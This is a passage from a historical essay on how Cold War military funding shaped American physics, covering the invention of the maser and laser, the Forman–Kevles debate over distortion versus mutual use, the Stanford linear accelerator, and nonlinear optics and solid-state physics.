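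Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had reached similar ideas and had his notes notarized in November 1957. In them he used the word "laser", with "light" in place of "microwave", and described a tube with mirrors at both ends, some months before Schawlow thought of one. Gould's list of uses included radar, communications and heating matter enough to cause nuclear fusion. He took his plans to TRG, a small company funded mostly by military contracts. TRG asked the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000 to test his schemes one at a time. ARPA, which had more money than it could easily spend and was looking for weapons against ballistic missiles, gave TRG $999,000 to test all the schemes at once.

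ARPA also made the project secret. Gould had belonged to a Marxist study group during the war and couldn't get a security clearance, so he couldn't work fully on the ideas the contract was funding. The secrecy hurt the military too, because TRG couldn't make full use of the person who knew the plans best.

### The 1959 conference and the five lasers of 1960

ONR staff, who had proposed the quantum electronics conference of September 1959, thought the maser was revolutionizing microwave technology. The organizers first planned to invite at most 75 people, but 162 registered. In *An International Conference on Quantum Electronics*, Irving Rowe of ONR wrote that the emphasis was on the underlying science and "not on the engineering design of devices". Participants discussed relaxation in crystals, the theoretical limits on an amplifier's noise, and atomic clocks, which could serve navigation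 or test theories of gravity. Rowe had reason to stress the science in a physicists' magazine, but the papers he summarizes support his account.

Only two of the speakers discussed lasers, according to Optica's *The Discovery of the Laser*. The conversations between sessions mattered more. Bromberg found that they accelerated the work of Maiman at Hughes and of Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson at IBM, who came home and dropped what they had been doing.

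Maiman learned at the conference that the other groups were in trouble. At Columbia, potassium vapor was darkening the glass tubes and attacking their seals. Maiman thought a solid would give more power and make a smaller, tougher device, and he chose pink ruby, an aluminum oxide crystal containing a little chromium. Schawlow had rejected pink ruby. Its light-emitting transition ends on the lowest energy level, where nearly all the chromium ions start, so at least half of them have to be excited before there is an inversion. A measurement by Irwin Wieder at Westinghouse also suggested that only about 1% of the light ruby absorbed went toward producing the inversion. Maiman distrusted the figure, and his own measurements gave a much higher one. He placed a ruby rod inside a spiral flash lamp and saw the first signs of laser action in mid-May 1960. His supervisor had doubted the plan, but Hughes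 let him carry it out with company funds.

Four more kinds of laser were working by the end of the year. Sorokin and Stevenson built two from calcium fluoride, one containing uranium and the other samarium. Schawlow and George Devlin at Bell Laboratories got a dark ruby laser to work, as did a group at Varian Associates. On December 13, Ali Javan, William Bennett and Donald Herriott at Bell operated a laser filled with helium and neon, the first to run continuously. In their tube, an electric current excites helium atoms, which pass their energy to neon atoms when they collide. Javan and Bennett spent much of their time studying these collisions, partly because they found them interesting. Bell had a commercial reason to pay for the work, since its managers hoped to send telephone traffic by light. At IBM, the head of the group expected the laser to be useful in the company's technology and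 to make its new laboratory better known.

None of the five lasers came from Columbia's Air Force contract or TRG's ARPA contract, though these were the two projects the military had paid specifically to build one. TRG did not have a working laser until 1962. This counts against any simple claim that military contracts produced the laser.

Still, the industrial laboratories were hardly independent of the military. In *How the Military Responded to the Laser* (1988), the historian Robert Seidel says Hughes had only one real customer, the military. Defense firms often paid for early research themselves so that they would own the inventions they later sold to the services. Even when a company paid for the final experiment, many of the people who built the first lasers had been trained or employed with military money. Maiman had just finished his maser for the Signal Corps, and his first laser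 used a ruby left over from maser experiments. Schawlow and Javan had both worked in Townes's group at Columbia. IBM's head of research, Emmanuel Piore, had been chief scientist at ONR.

### The military takes up the laser

In January 1962 Major General August Schomburg, who headed the Army Ordnance Missile Command, wrote that the laser might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons since the atomic bomb. Defense Department spending on laser research outside its own laboratories rose from about $1.5 million in 1960 to about $12 million in 1962 and $20 million in fiscal 1963. Invention & Technology reports that about 400 companies were doing laser research in 1962. By 1964 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had found more than 500 groups studying the laser.

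The Army hoped to guide antitank missiles with laser beams and to shoot down ballistic missiles, while the Air Force was thinking mostly about space, including communications and satellite tracking. To secure a supply of trained people, the Army's research office gave about $2.7 million for optics to 23 universities, with the stated aim of stimulating "defense oriented research in modern optics". A university could use equipment bought with such a grant for many kinds of experiment, but students who learned optics on it would be learning a subject that had grown partly because the Army wanted specialists.

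Some officials were skeptical of the weapons. Albert Weinstein, who managed the field at the Pentagon, worried that radiation weapons would become a "glamour wagon" for questionable projects. William Culver, an optics expert at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised ARPA, thought the chances of achieving very high power were much less than even. He still proposed that a group of experts look into it. The group included Townes, who had taken leave from Columbia in 1959 to direct the institute's research. The experts met at the end of 1961 and recommended a high-priority program. ONR ran it under the name Project Seaside, and it produced four prototypes of high-power laser weapons.

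The prototypes led to nothing the military could use against missiles. The *Award ceremony speech* for the 1964 Nobel Prize, which Townes shared with Prokhorov and Basov, dismissed the long-distance "death ray" as a myth. The services kept trying and had spent $1.5 billion on high-energy lasers by 1980. They did better with modest devices. Rangefinders became standard equipment, and aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam within a decade of Maiman's experiment. Seidel reports that the government still accounted for about 60% of the laser market in 1980. By 1993, according to Bloembergen, the civilian market was at least three times as large as the military one.

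### Military needs and physicists' aims

Bloembergen thinks the pioneers' main motive was the physics, although he grants that hopes for military uses initially lay behind much of the funding. As evidence, he cites their publication of most of the early steps in the *Physical Review* and its offshoot *Physical Review Letters*. This shows that they regarded the work as physics and that journal editors usually agreed, but not why the problems seemed attractive in the first place. But Bloembergen also notes that *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report of the first laser, probably because its editor, who by 1959 thought too much of the field was about devices, had stopped taking letters on masers unless they contributed significantly to basic physics.

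The military and academic physicists both wanted millimeter waves, so the work cannot be sorted by who wanted each result. Bromberg also points out that the two sides overlapped. Academic physicists sat on military committees, and the scientists at ONR and the Air Force office often felt strong loyalty to their own disciplines. The program officer who encouraged Townes to try shorter wavelengths may have cared about the spectroscopy as well as the radar.

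The cases where the two aims separated are more useful. In 1951 Townes's group gave up millimeter waves and kept working on the ammonia maser, which at first met no military requirement. The Army continued to support the laboratory. The group took its method of separating ammonia molecules from molecular-beam physics, and continued the project on its own judgment when Rabi and Kusch wanted it stopped. The physicists were about as free as they believed they were when they designed and built the maser.

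The laboratory's later reports also suggest that its physicists kept the military wording and studied what they liked. The Columbia Radiation Laboratory's *Research Investigation Directed Toward Extending the Useful Range of the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (1963) is a progress report to the Army, Navy and Air Force. Its title could describe the Navy's problem of 1950, but most of its contents are measurements of atoms and molecules, including a lithium experiment meant to test calculations for atoms with three electrons. One chapter, "Magnetrons and Special Devices", is named after the tubes that power radar sets, but the devices in it are a lamp and some ultraviolet polarizers. The laboratory's 1974 report had the same title and included work on the frictionless flow of liquid helium.

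However, the physicists still mostly liked to study the resonances of atoms and molecules, the specialty that radar had made possible. Forman's argument is about this kind of influence, which a physicist would not have noticed as interference. Townes got the 1.25-centimeter equipment and learned about feedback through wartime radar, and Cold War military budgets supported a large laboratory where he could spend three years on a doubtful idea.

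Military needs mattered most after 1958. ARPA wanted beam weapons, which explains the size and secrecy of TRG's contract, and the services' competing missions explain much of the rush into high-power lasers. Spectroscopists needed a pure, steady frequency and had no use for a beam that could destroy a missile. Without military demand, Bell and IBM would probably still have built lasers for their own purposes, since Townes and Schawlow had published the design, but it is much less likely that 500 groups would have been working on them by 1964.

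## Why did Daniel Kevles and others answer that the use was mutual?

Daniel Kevles, a historian at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), published "Cold War and Hot Physics" in 1990, three years after Forman's article appeared in the same journal. He accepted much of what Forman had found. In the abstract of an earlier version, a Caltech working paper, Kevles calls the defense agencies the principal patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957 and agrees that physics became part of the national security system. But he describes the result as "a diversification of physics and its integration across a broad front" into military research and development.

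Kevles prefers "diversification" to "distortion" because he doubts that there was a true physics to distort. As Wang summarizes his argument, most physicists welcomed the change and were not at all unhappy about what they contributed to national security. Their willingness doesn't refute Forman, who had also described physicists accepting military money eagerly. He and Kevles disagree about whether physicists understood the bargain and whether physics lost anything by it.

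### The Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States entered the war within days. Kevles (1988) devoted a separate paper, *K1S2*, to Korea, science and the state. Forman also wrote about the war's effect on federal science policy. Isaac (2007), in *The Human Sciences in Cold War America*, cites them together, so they don't disagree about the war's importance.

The Korean War helps to explain why spending stayed high and why physicists were content with military funding. In 1946 a physicist could regard his Navy contract as a stopgap until Congress founded a civilian agency. By 1951 American troops were fighting in Korea and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, so the same physicist might well have had his own reasons for wanting the country well armed. But the war can't explain why physicists' money came from defense agencies, which by Forman's count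 already supplied nearly all of it in 1949.

Forman could fairly reply that a physicist who takes up radar out of patriotism has still changed direction, even if he consented to the change. But this physicist knows why he changed. The Korean War is therefore weak evidence against Forman's claim that military needs redirected research, and stronger evidence against his claim about false consciousness, at least for physicists who chose defense work openly.

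### Physicists as advisers

Kevles also gives physicists a larger part in making policy, since their advice helped decide what the government bought. The summer studies show that scientists could influence their patron as well as serve it. Holbrow writes in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* that the studies led to large projects, some of which reshaped American defenses, sometimes against the wishes of the military.

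Holbrow dates the decline of that influence to the 1960s, when the services developed their own experts and politicians became less willing to accept technical limits on policy. In 1960 the Defense Department began funding JASON, a select group of scientists who work on security problems each summer with unusual independence, but its advice has had less impact than the early studies did. Kevles's article ends in 1956, so it covers the years when physicists had the most bargaining power.

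Forman could answer that influence over weapons is different from freedom in research. A physicist may win an argument with the generals about air defense and still work in a laboratory that depends on their money. Also, only a few physicists ever advised at that level.

Advising could also change what the advisers studied. In a 2015 article summarized by Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson traced nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light, to the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field's founders moved easily between secret research for military contractors, including the RAND Corporation, and open research at elite universities. Both Kevles and Forman could accept Wilson's facts, Kevles as an example of physics expanding into a new field and Forman as an example of it expanding in the direction the military wanted.

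### Growth in particle physics and electronics

Kevles's best evidence for diversification is that particle physics flourished alongside fields with direct military uses, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics. Particle physics should have shrunk if military money had simply turned physicists into engineers. According to Wang, the AEC was planning by 1954 to fund one large accelerator a year. Particle physics remained the most prestigious branch of American physics even as solid-state physics became the most populous.

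One possible reply is that a branch of physics can grow while its share of funding shrinks. If a branch received a fifth of all physics money before the war and a twentieth afterward, while the total grew 25-fold, its budget would be about six times larger. Its members would probably remember a golden age, though their share had fallen by three-quarters. Kevles's word "flourished" fits the growth in the budget, and Forman's thesis fits the decline in the share. Even with good figures for every branch, a historian would have to decide which mattered more.

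Forman could also argue that particle physics was really a defense field, since the AEC paid for it partly to keep a reserve of trained physicists. That would explain why the government funded accelerators, but it wouldn't show that the funding changed the questions asked by the physicists who used them, as the distortion thesis claims.

### Schweber, Sapolsky and Geiger

Several other historians described the relationship in similar terms. Silvan Schweber, who had trained as a physicist, called his 1988 essay on ONR and the growth of American physics "The mutual embrace of science and the military". The phrase suits Kevles's argument, but Schweber was a close friend of Forman's and admired his work. Physicists and the Navy could both have welcomed the relationship even if it changed the physicists.

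Wang, drawing on Harvey Sapolsky's history of ONR, *Science and the Navy* (1990), says that just after the war ONR had a monopoly on government funding in nuclear physics, as in much of the rest of science. A physicist who disliked the Navy's terms in 1947 had few other sources of funding. The AEC began to compete in the late 1940s and dominated high-energy physics by the mid-1950s. Although the AEC was a civilian agency, many physicists complained of its red tape and its habit of managing their projects too closely. Their complaints suggest that the military share of the budget is a poor measure of how much freedom physicists lost.

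Roger Geiger, who studied American university research of the years 1945 to 1970, thought Forman and Leslie were wrong to picture academic scientists being dragged away from basic research toward applications. Especially in the early part of the period, he wrote, "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided". Until the funding crisis of the late 1960s, the defense establishment was willing to pay for a good deal of basic research, and the scientists were often satisfied that their work was fundamental.

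But Forman's theory predicts the same agreement, since physicists may have learned to want what the Navy paid for. To decide between the two accounts, historians need cases in which they can trace physicists' interests as the funding changed.

Weisel, who quotes Geiger, follows plasma physics as support for fusion research fell and rose. He partly agrees with Geiger, because work aimed at a fusion reactor often defined the frontier of basic plasma physics. But when fusion research revived in the 1970s, the pressure for results and the AEC's management narrowed what plasma physicists treated as basic. Weisel thinks the field was easy to redirect because its members wanted to describe many kinds of plasma behavior and had no single central question. The patron wanted energy more than weapons, so the example shows that a patron with a practical goal can redirect a field, whether or not the patron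 is military. It also suggests that particle physicists, who agreed much more closely on what they were looking for, may have been harder to redirect.

### The fight over the Stanford accelerator

Particle physics is therefore a favorable field for Kevles's argument, and Wang's study of the Stanford accelerator follows one project in that field from proposal to approval. Electrons radiate away much of their energy when they travel in circles, so Stanford's physicists had developed accelerators that ran in a straight line. In 1957 they proposed one two miles long and called it Project M, where the M stood partly for "monster".

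The physicists sent their $78 million proposal to the AEC, ONR and NSF because officials had told them that no policy settled which agency should pay. They justified the machine almost entirely by its value to physics and offered to open it to qualified scientists from any institution. The AEC wanted to keep its lead in the field and to put new accelerators in its own laboratories. ONR had paid for Stanford's earlier machines and resented losing the subject to the AEC, while the NSF wanted a larger role but had little money.

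Sputnik brought the matter to the White House. Soon after the launch in October 1957, Eisenhower noticed accelerators in the defense budget and asked why the military was paying for such research. His science adviser, James Killian, had James Fisk of Bell Laboratories look into it. Fisk strongly recommended the Stanford machine, on its merits and for national prestige, and wanted all three agencies to share the cost. The Defense Department approved $3 million in March 1958, but the AEC refused to join.

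Killian and the AEC then set up a panel under Emmanuel Piore, the former chief scientist of ONR. The hardest questions came from other physicists. Stanford wanted an accelerator that would start by giving each electron 15 billion electron volts of energy and could be expanded to reach 45 billion. Isidor Rabi, who had once told Townes to stop work on the maser, thought this far exceeded what physics needed. Hans Bethe said 7 billion was the highest energy at which physicists knew there were interesting things to study. The Stanford group admitted they had no specific scientific reason yet for 45 billion, but answered that physicists had often used instruments in unexpected ways, and listed fundamental problems that might require the higher energy. They did not appeal to Soviet competition. The panel backed the accelerator in November 1958, with a compromise starting energy of 10 billion.

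When Killian's group met Eisenhower on April 2, 1959, Edwin McMillan, a Berkeley physicist from the panel, explained particle physics to the president and stressed Soviet progress in it. Eisenhower readily approved the machine, though he was uneasy about letting the public associate it with the military. ONR had offered to sponsor the machine alone, and the Stanford physicists hoped it would. But the budget bureau gave the project to the AEC. Herbert York, the nuclear physicist who directed research at the Pentagon, didn't resist, because he agreed with Eisenhower that the Defense Department should not be the main supporter of science.

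Congress took more than two more years to approve the machine. The AEC's chairman, John McCone, disliked the growing influence of scientists in government and worried about the cost. It also disturbed him that Edward Ginzton, who was to direct construction, had become chairman of the company expected to supply key parts. Ginzton gave up the directorship, and the company withdrew as a supplier. Republicans accused the Democrats on the congressional committee of stalling so that Richard Nixon couldn't attend a groundbreaking during the 1960 presidential campaign. Congress approved the machine in September 1961, by which time its price was $114 million. Stanford finished the main construction in about four years and under budget. Experiments there later provided strong evidence for quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

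### What the accelerator shows for each side

Much of this supports Kevles. The physicists thought of the machine, and other physicists settled its energy by arguing about physics. The Stanford group also won the right to control its design and construction, which mattered a great deal to the group's leader, Wolfgang Panofsky, who feared state control of science. The military got no weapon from the project, and Pentagon leaders were wary of something so large with so little direct military relevance. Some officials looked for such relevance afterward. According to a paper for the White House science staff, linear accelerators had at times figured in plans to defeat nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles, but nothing had come of these plans. The staff was trying to justify a machine that physicists had already designed for other purposes.

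Forman's side can cite moments when the project nearly failed. In March 1960 the budget director wanted to leave it out of the next year's request. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, replied that national prestige was at stake and that here the country could compete with the Soviets "from strength rather than from weakness". According to Wang, this argument worked at once. A year later the new president, John F. Kennedy, visited the AEC and remarked on charts showing an American accelerator of 12.5 billion electron volts beside a Soviet one of 50 billion. His hosts hurried to explain that the American machine was better in other ways. Although the physicists had chosen the project for scientific reasons, its survival depended on people who were thinking about the Soviet Union.

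Wang also thinks that Eisenhower and Kennedy supported the accelerator partly to reward their science advisers for help with the arms race and arms control. The use was mutual in a literal sense, since physicists gave advice on weapons and their colleagues got a particle accelerator. Forman could reply that if physicists could only get such a machine because some of them were useful to the national security state, then their field was less independent than its daily research suggested. This reply has some force, but it is about what physicists had to do for their money, and it doesn't dispute that they decided the content of particle physics themselves.

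The case also shows an effect that neither historian's main claim describes. Eugene Wigner, a Princeton physicist, told McCone that the accelerator would endanger national defense by drawing young scientists into particle physics and away from military research. Glenn Seaborg, a member of the president's committee, worried that high-energy physics would expand at the expense of low-energy physics, and Kennedy's budget director feared that it would squeeze other sciences. In their view, the Cold War was pulling resources toward the least practical part of physics. This would be a distortion in the opposite direction from the pull toward applications that Forman describes. Kevles can call it diversification, but we learn little from that word about the fields that might have received the money instead.

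Wang concludes that the case "seems to support" Kevles's view that science and the state depended on each other. He adds that after Sputnik, scientists felt less dependent on the military than they had in the years Forman and Kevles studied. Federal money for basic research at universities rose from $127 million in 1958 to $564 million in 1964, and ONR had to ask the president's science committee for support against the AEC. Physicists looking for money in 1950 had no such committee to support them. Wang also objects to asking who was using whom, because neither party was a single body. Physicists fought other physicists over the accelerator, and the budget bureau fought the science advisers. Several of the most important people, such as Piore and Killian, belonged to both science and government.

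### Is the question about patronage too narrow?

Later historians extended this objection. Heyck and Kaiser observe that earlier writers often told the history of American science in the Cold War as a modern version of Faust, the scholar who sells his soul to the devil. In their view, the relationship between science and the state varied by agency and by scientist, and they doubt that there was ever a single Cold War science. Research could also serve purposes beyond its sponsor's. One of their examples is game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Scholars developed its tools to study war, and others later made them vital to peace studies and applied them in evolutionary biology.

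Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, concedes more to Forman. She thinks the effects of military funding were "pervasive and pernicious" and that most of the money came with conditions, even where patrons kept their distance. But she finds histories that trace the funding increasingly claustrophobic. They leave out large areas of science in which the military had no particular interest, and they can't explain why senior officials believed that paying for pure science would help win the Cold War, or why much of the public agreed. She also suspects that historians who carefully separate military from civilian science end up excusing civilian science for its own service to American nationalism.

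Wolfe's explanation is that the government wanted to show the world that American science was open, international and free from political interference. While Soviet leaders praised science for its practical results, American leaders praised it for its freedom. Wolfe thinks this was part of the reason for putting the AEC under civilian control. Eisenhower's unease about linking the Stanford accelerator with the military fits her account well. If the government wanted to display free research itself, a physicist could serve the state by choosing his problems with complete freedom. Forman would then be right that the state had a use for pure physics, even if physicists were doing the physics they wanted, as Kevles argues.

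This works better for particle physics than for quantum electronics, where the services said they wanted devices. Despite the variety that Heyck and Kaiser describe, historians still have to ask whether the patron changed the research in each field. Naomi Oreskes asked this about the Navy and oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). According to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review, she concluded that the Navy did change the research, and she used detailed case studies to show how its interests came to shape the priorities and practices of American oceanographers.

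## Did physicists in defense-funded fields give up fundamental questions?

Forman tested his thesis on quantum electronics. Joan Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* draws on the papers of physicists in that field and in neighboring quantum optics, which studies light as photons, and finds that the same people worked on both devices and fundamental questions. Some even worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics, which concern what the theory implies about the world, such as what happens in a measurement, rather than how to calculate with it. No weapon depended on the answers, so this is the work that military money should have drawn physicists away from, if it drew them away from anything.

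Olival Freire, a historian of physics, reports in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* that Bromberg also thought research on devices led to fundamental problems, which in turn suggested new devices. Bromberg's detailed evidence comes from the career of one physicist, Marlan Scully.

### Marlan Scully's two kinds of physics

Scully took his doctorate at Yale in the 1960s under Willis Lamb, who had made the famous microwave measurement of hydrogen. Lamb had a theory of the laser that applied quantum mechanics to the atoms but treated the light as an ordinary wave. Below a threshold power, a laser gives off disordered light, much as a lamp does. Far above it, the light is almost as regular as a radio wave. Lamb's theory left open how the disordered light becomes regular if light consists of photons, and he wanted to know the answer. Scully worked out the probability of finding each possible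 number of photons in the laser as the atoms add photons and others are lost at the mirrors. In an interview with David Zierler (2021), published as *Marlan Scully*, he called his thesis topic "a somewhat philosophical issue".

While working with Lamb, Scully also learned about laser gyroscopes, on which he later consulted for Litton Industries. A gyroscope of this kind measures rotation, so an aircraft or missile can use it to navigate without signals from outside. Two laser beams travel in opposite directions around a ring of mirrors. When the ring turns, one beam has slightly farther to go than the other, and their frequencies separate by

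Δf = 4AΩ / λP

where A is the area inside the ring, P is the distance around it, λ is the wavelength and Ω is the rate of rotation. In a square ring with sides of 10 centimeters, the Earth's rotation shifts the frequencies of red light by at most about 12 cycles per second. The light itself oscillates nearly 500 trillion times per second. The random emission of photons makes its frequency wander a little, which limits the accuracy of the gyroscope. A theory of the laser's fluctuations is therefore useful to someone designing a gyroscope and to someone who wants to know what laser light is.

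Scully's best-known contribution to foundations is the quantum eraser. Atoms sent one at a time through a pair of slits gradually build up a pattern of bands on a screen. The bands disappear if a detector records which slit each atom used. The physicist Eugene Wigner took seriously the idea that this requires an observer's mind. Scully showed that the detector is enough, even if nobody looks at it, because its state becomes linked to the atom's path. He then calculated that erasing the detector's record brings the bands back, provided that the experimenter sorts the atoms by the outcome of the erasure. Julian Schwinger, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the quantum theory of light and matter, spent a summer with Scully and Berthold Englert trying to prove this wrong. Schwinger changed his mind, and the three published together.

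The connection between Scully's basic and applied work is clearest in a later project. In Munich, his group learned that atoms in a carefully prepared combination of energy states could cancel some of a laser's noise. Physicists in Russia were using a similar effect to cancel absorption. If atoms in the lower state can't absorb light, a laser can work with a small number of excited atoms, without a population inversion. Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, tried for a year to build such a laser and failed. Scully and Edward Fry then got one working at Texas A&M University within six weeks, with money from George Mitchell, a pioneer of fracking. After the anthrax mailings of 2001, Scully adapted the idea to detect a chemical in anthrax spores. DARPA, formerly ARPA, gave him $1 million to find out why the method wouldn't work, and later gave him $10 million to develop it.

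This is a good example of a fundamental idea leading to a device, but it happened after the Cold War, and a private donor paid for the decisive experiment. Scully's earlier funding is more relevant to Forman's argument. From about 1970 he worked at the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center. Scully says its founder, Aden Meinel, had offered to work on satellite optics for the Air Force if the Air Force built him a large center. When Scully described his own physics, Meinel told him it was "important too", which Scully took to mean that money was more urgent. He raised it from the Air Force's laboratory in Albuquerque and from Los Alamos, among others. He also had NSF grants, but says the NSF did not then pay for anything as large as the center.

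In the 1980s Scully advised the Air Force laboratory on lasers for destroying missiles. He spent part of each year at the Max Planck Institute for Quantum Optics in Munich, which funded him with "no questions asked", and he and Schwinger worked on the eraser there. So a German civilian institute supported at least some of his least practical research. We can't conclude from his career that the American military would have paid for all of it.

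Scully also let the job market guide him. As a student he found general relativity fascinating, but thought it "no place to spend your time" because he wanted to put applied physics first. He still tells students to learn something applied, and compares it to a ranch boy learning to weld. This looks much like the influence Forman described, but Scully talks about it openly, so it is hard to say he was under an illusion. He was thinking of industrial jobs as much as military grants.

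Scully's career disproves the claim that defense work left no room for foundational questions, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues pursued both. He was unusually productive and unusually interested in the meaning of quantum mechanics, so he doesn't represent the average laser physicist.

Other evidence suggests that few physicists did combine them. Freire studied the physicists who carried out the first experimental tests of Bell's theorem, between 1965 and 1982. The theorem shows that no theory in which separated particles have definite properties, unaffected by one another, can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Freire calls these physicists "quantum dissenters" because most of the profession thought the founders of quantum mechanics had settled such questions long ago. Del Santo (2020), in *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context*,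 gives the war and the new, especially military, priorities that followed as one reason why foundational questions disappeared from physicists' agendas.

These are different explanations. If physicists ignored foundations because they thought Niels Bohr and his colleagues had already dealt with them, the subject might have been just as unpopular under civilian funding. Kaiser adds a third cause, the crowded postwar classroom. Physicists neglected foundations for decades while defense money was plentiful, but they later revived the subject partly with tools from optics, a field that defense money had built up. Many of those who took up Bell's theorem had trained in optics, and Bromberg's *New Instruments and the Meaning of Quantum Mechanics* (2008) traces two 1980s experiments on Bohr's ideas to new instruments.

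### Nonlinear optics and the missile problem

In "The Consultants" (2015), Benjamin Wilson starts with a military problem, the use of lasers against missiles, and traces the physics that came out of it. He identifies the founders of nonlinear optics as a few academic physicists who advised the Institute for Defense Analyses, including Townes, Bloembergen, Keith Brueckner and Norman Kroll.

When light enters a material, its electric field E pushes the electrons back and forth. The displaced charges, which physicists describe by the polarization P, give off light of their own. In weak light P is proportional to E, so the light comes out at the frequency at which it went in. In intense light, further terms matter:

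P = ε₀(χ₁E + χ₂E² + χ₃E³ + …)

Here ε₀ is a constant and the χ's describe the material. If the field varies as cos ωt, its square contains a part that varies as cos 2ωt, and the material gives off light at twice the original frequency. Deep red light from a ruby laser, with a wavelength of 694 nanometers, becomes ultraviolet light at 347 nanometers. Blue laser pointers today often use this effect, as *Classical light vs. nonclassical light* (2017) mentions.

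The cubed term matters more for weapons because it makes the speed of light in the material depend on the light's intensity. A laser beam is usually brightest in the middle, so in most materials the middle travels more slowly than the edges, and the beam bends inward as if through a lens. This makes the middle brighter still. Above a certain power, the beam can collapse into a thread intense enough to crack glass. Another effect, stimulated Raman scattering, transfers energy from the beam to vibrating molecules and to light of a lower frequency.

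The consultants had to work out how to generate an extremely powerful laser pulse and send it through the atmosphere. These problems led them to self-focusing, which can destroy the laser from inside, and scattering, which can weaken the beam on its way to the target. Wilson thinks the world of the defense consultants gave the field its peculiar shape and content. This influence is easiest to see in the choice of problems, since someone who wanted to use lasers for telephone calls or delicate spectroscopy would have had much less reason to worry about what happens at extreme power. It doesn't appear in the equations, which hold for any intense beam, whatever its purpose.

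Brueckner's work shows how a military study could lead to research on another subject. In 1963 he organized a summer study of high-power lasers at the institute. According to *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023), it was one of the first places where people discussed using lasers to cause nuclear fusion. By 1974 he and his colleagues at a private company were compressing small glass-shelled targets with laser pulses and detecting neutrons from them. *Post-2000 Nonlinear Optical Materials and Measurements* (2023) notes that the fusion program also had to develop special glasses to prevent self-focusing. According to Weisel, the government kept research on lasers and plasmas secret until 1972 because of its military uses.

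Nonlinear optics, however, began before the missile problem. Hecht's *Lasers and the Growth of Nonlinear Optics* traces it to 1926, when two Russian physicists, Sergey Vavilov and Vadim Levshin, found that a material absorbed a smaller share of light when the light was very bright. Vavilov named the field in 1944. In March 1961, at an open meeting of the Optical Society of America, Peter Franken thought of doubling the frequency of laser light while his mind wandered from talks about communications and other applications. By Scully's account, Lamb told Franken that it wouldn't work because a laser beam didn't contain enough photons. Franken went home to Michigan and did it anyway with a student, Allen Hill.

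Franken started the subject before the institute's group of experts met at the end of 1961. These consultants may have made it grow faster and pushed it toward high power. Physics Today therefore overstates Wilson's argument when it describes the whole field as the offspring of missile defense.

Wilson still goes further than Forman, who could only suggest that physicists came home from military studies with new research ideas. Wilson found a group for whom this plausibly happened, and he thinks "patronage" is the wrong word. No agency wrote a contract for a new branch of optics. The physicists heard about the military problem as advisers, found that it raised interesting questions, and took the unclassified parts back to their universities. In *Interview of Norman Kroll* (Aaserud 1986), Kroll describes taking part in laser studies for JASON, the summer advisory group. This was an unexpected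 turn for a physicist who had worked with Lamb on the theory of the hydrogen measurement and pursued particle physics. But Kroll had also worked on radar tubes at Columbia early in his career, so his interest in devices was not new.

The article is based mainly on a handful of very well-connected people. That is enough for studying how a field was founded, since a few founders can have a great deal of influence, but not for drawing conclusions about the hundreds of physicists who joined later. A student who measured frequency doubling in a new crystal in 1968 might never have heard of the missile studies.

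The connection also lasted into the 1980s. After President Reagan announced a missile defense program in 1983, the American Physical Society asked Bloembergen to lead an independent review of the program's beam weapons. Most of the reviewers worked or consulted for organizations that the program funded, according to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018). Twenty years after the first studies, the society evidently had trouble finding experts on intense light who had no stake in the weapons.

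Physicists could also use military equipment to study fundamental questions. In another project, described in Labocine's *Benjamin Wilson*, Wilson examined a precise test of general relativity that used an Air Force-funded radar built for tracking missiles.

### Solid-state physics and the meaning of "fundamental"

Lasers and nonlinear optics were small fields compared with solid-state physics, which became the largest branch of American physics. Solid-state physics was practical from the start, but mainly because of industry. In *When condensed-matter physics became king*, Martin (2019) describes how Roman Smoluchowski, a physicist at General Electric, proposed in the 1940s that the American Physical Society create a division for the physics of metals. Physicists in industry felt that the society neglected them. The society's council found the proposal too obviously industrial, and its secretary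 suggested the broader category of the solid state. The society approved the new division in 1947.

The Harvard theorist John Van Vleck opposed the original plan partly because it would bring in metallurgists and engineers, whom he did not consider true physicists. Admitting people who already did applied work would make physics as a whole more applied, even if nobody changed their research. This may explain some of the shift that Forman attributed to military money.

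The most useful evidence on the effect of military money itself is the history of the National Magnet Laboratory at MIT, which Martin tells from the laboratory's records in *Fundamental Disputations*. The laboratory opened in 1960 with money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Its founder, Francis Bitter, considered research fundamental if it produced general principles that people in other fields could use. The proposal that persuaded the Air Force promised magnetic fields of up to 250,000 gauss, several hundred thousand times the strength of the Earth's, for "fundamental research in solid state and low temperature physics".

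The laboratory did the basic research it had promised. In 1965 its staff of 38 published 61 papers, including 19 in the *Physical Review* or *Physical Review Letters*, the main journals for basic physics, and only eight in the *Journal of Applied Physics*. The director, Benjamin Lax, later recalled that the Air Force had discouraged the laboratory from including applied research in its charter. This suggests that military patrons did not always push physicists toward work on devices.

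By 1967 budgets were tight and the Air Force wanted practical results. Lax called it "a complete change from the past". In 1968 the staff published 18 papers in the *Journal of Applied Physics*, as many as in the two basic journals combined. The laboratory later started a medical program and a magnetically levitated train project, which Lax resented. Henry Kolm, who ran the train project, told him that such work was a long-neglected duty of scientists.

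Judging by the journal counts, the laboratory seems to have added applied research while keeping its basic research going, which isn't quite the change Lax feared. The number of papers in the two basic journals barely moved, from 19 to 18, while the number in the applied journal more than doubled. These counts are crude, as Martin admits, since a paper on a basic question can appear in an applied journal. But they come from one laboratory with the same director and patron, so they are better evidence of the patron's influence than a comparison between different fields. They also suggest that the Air Force's generosity mattered more than its military mission, since it willingly paid for basic work while money was plentiful and began to press for applications when money ran short.

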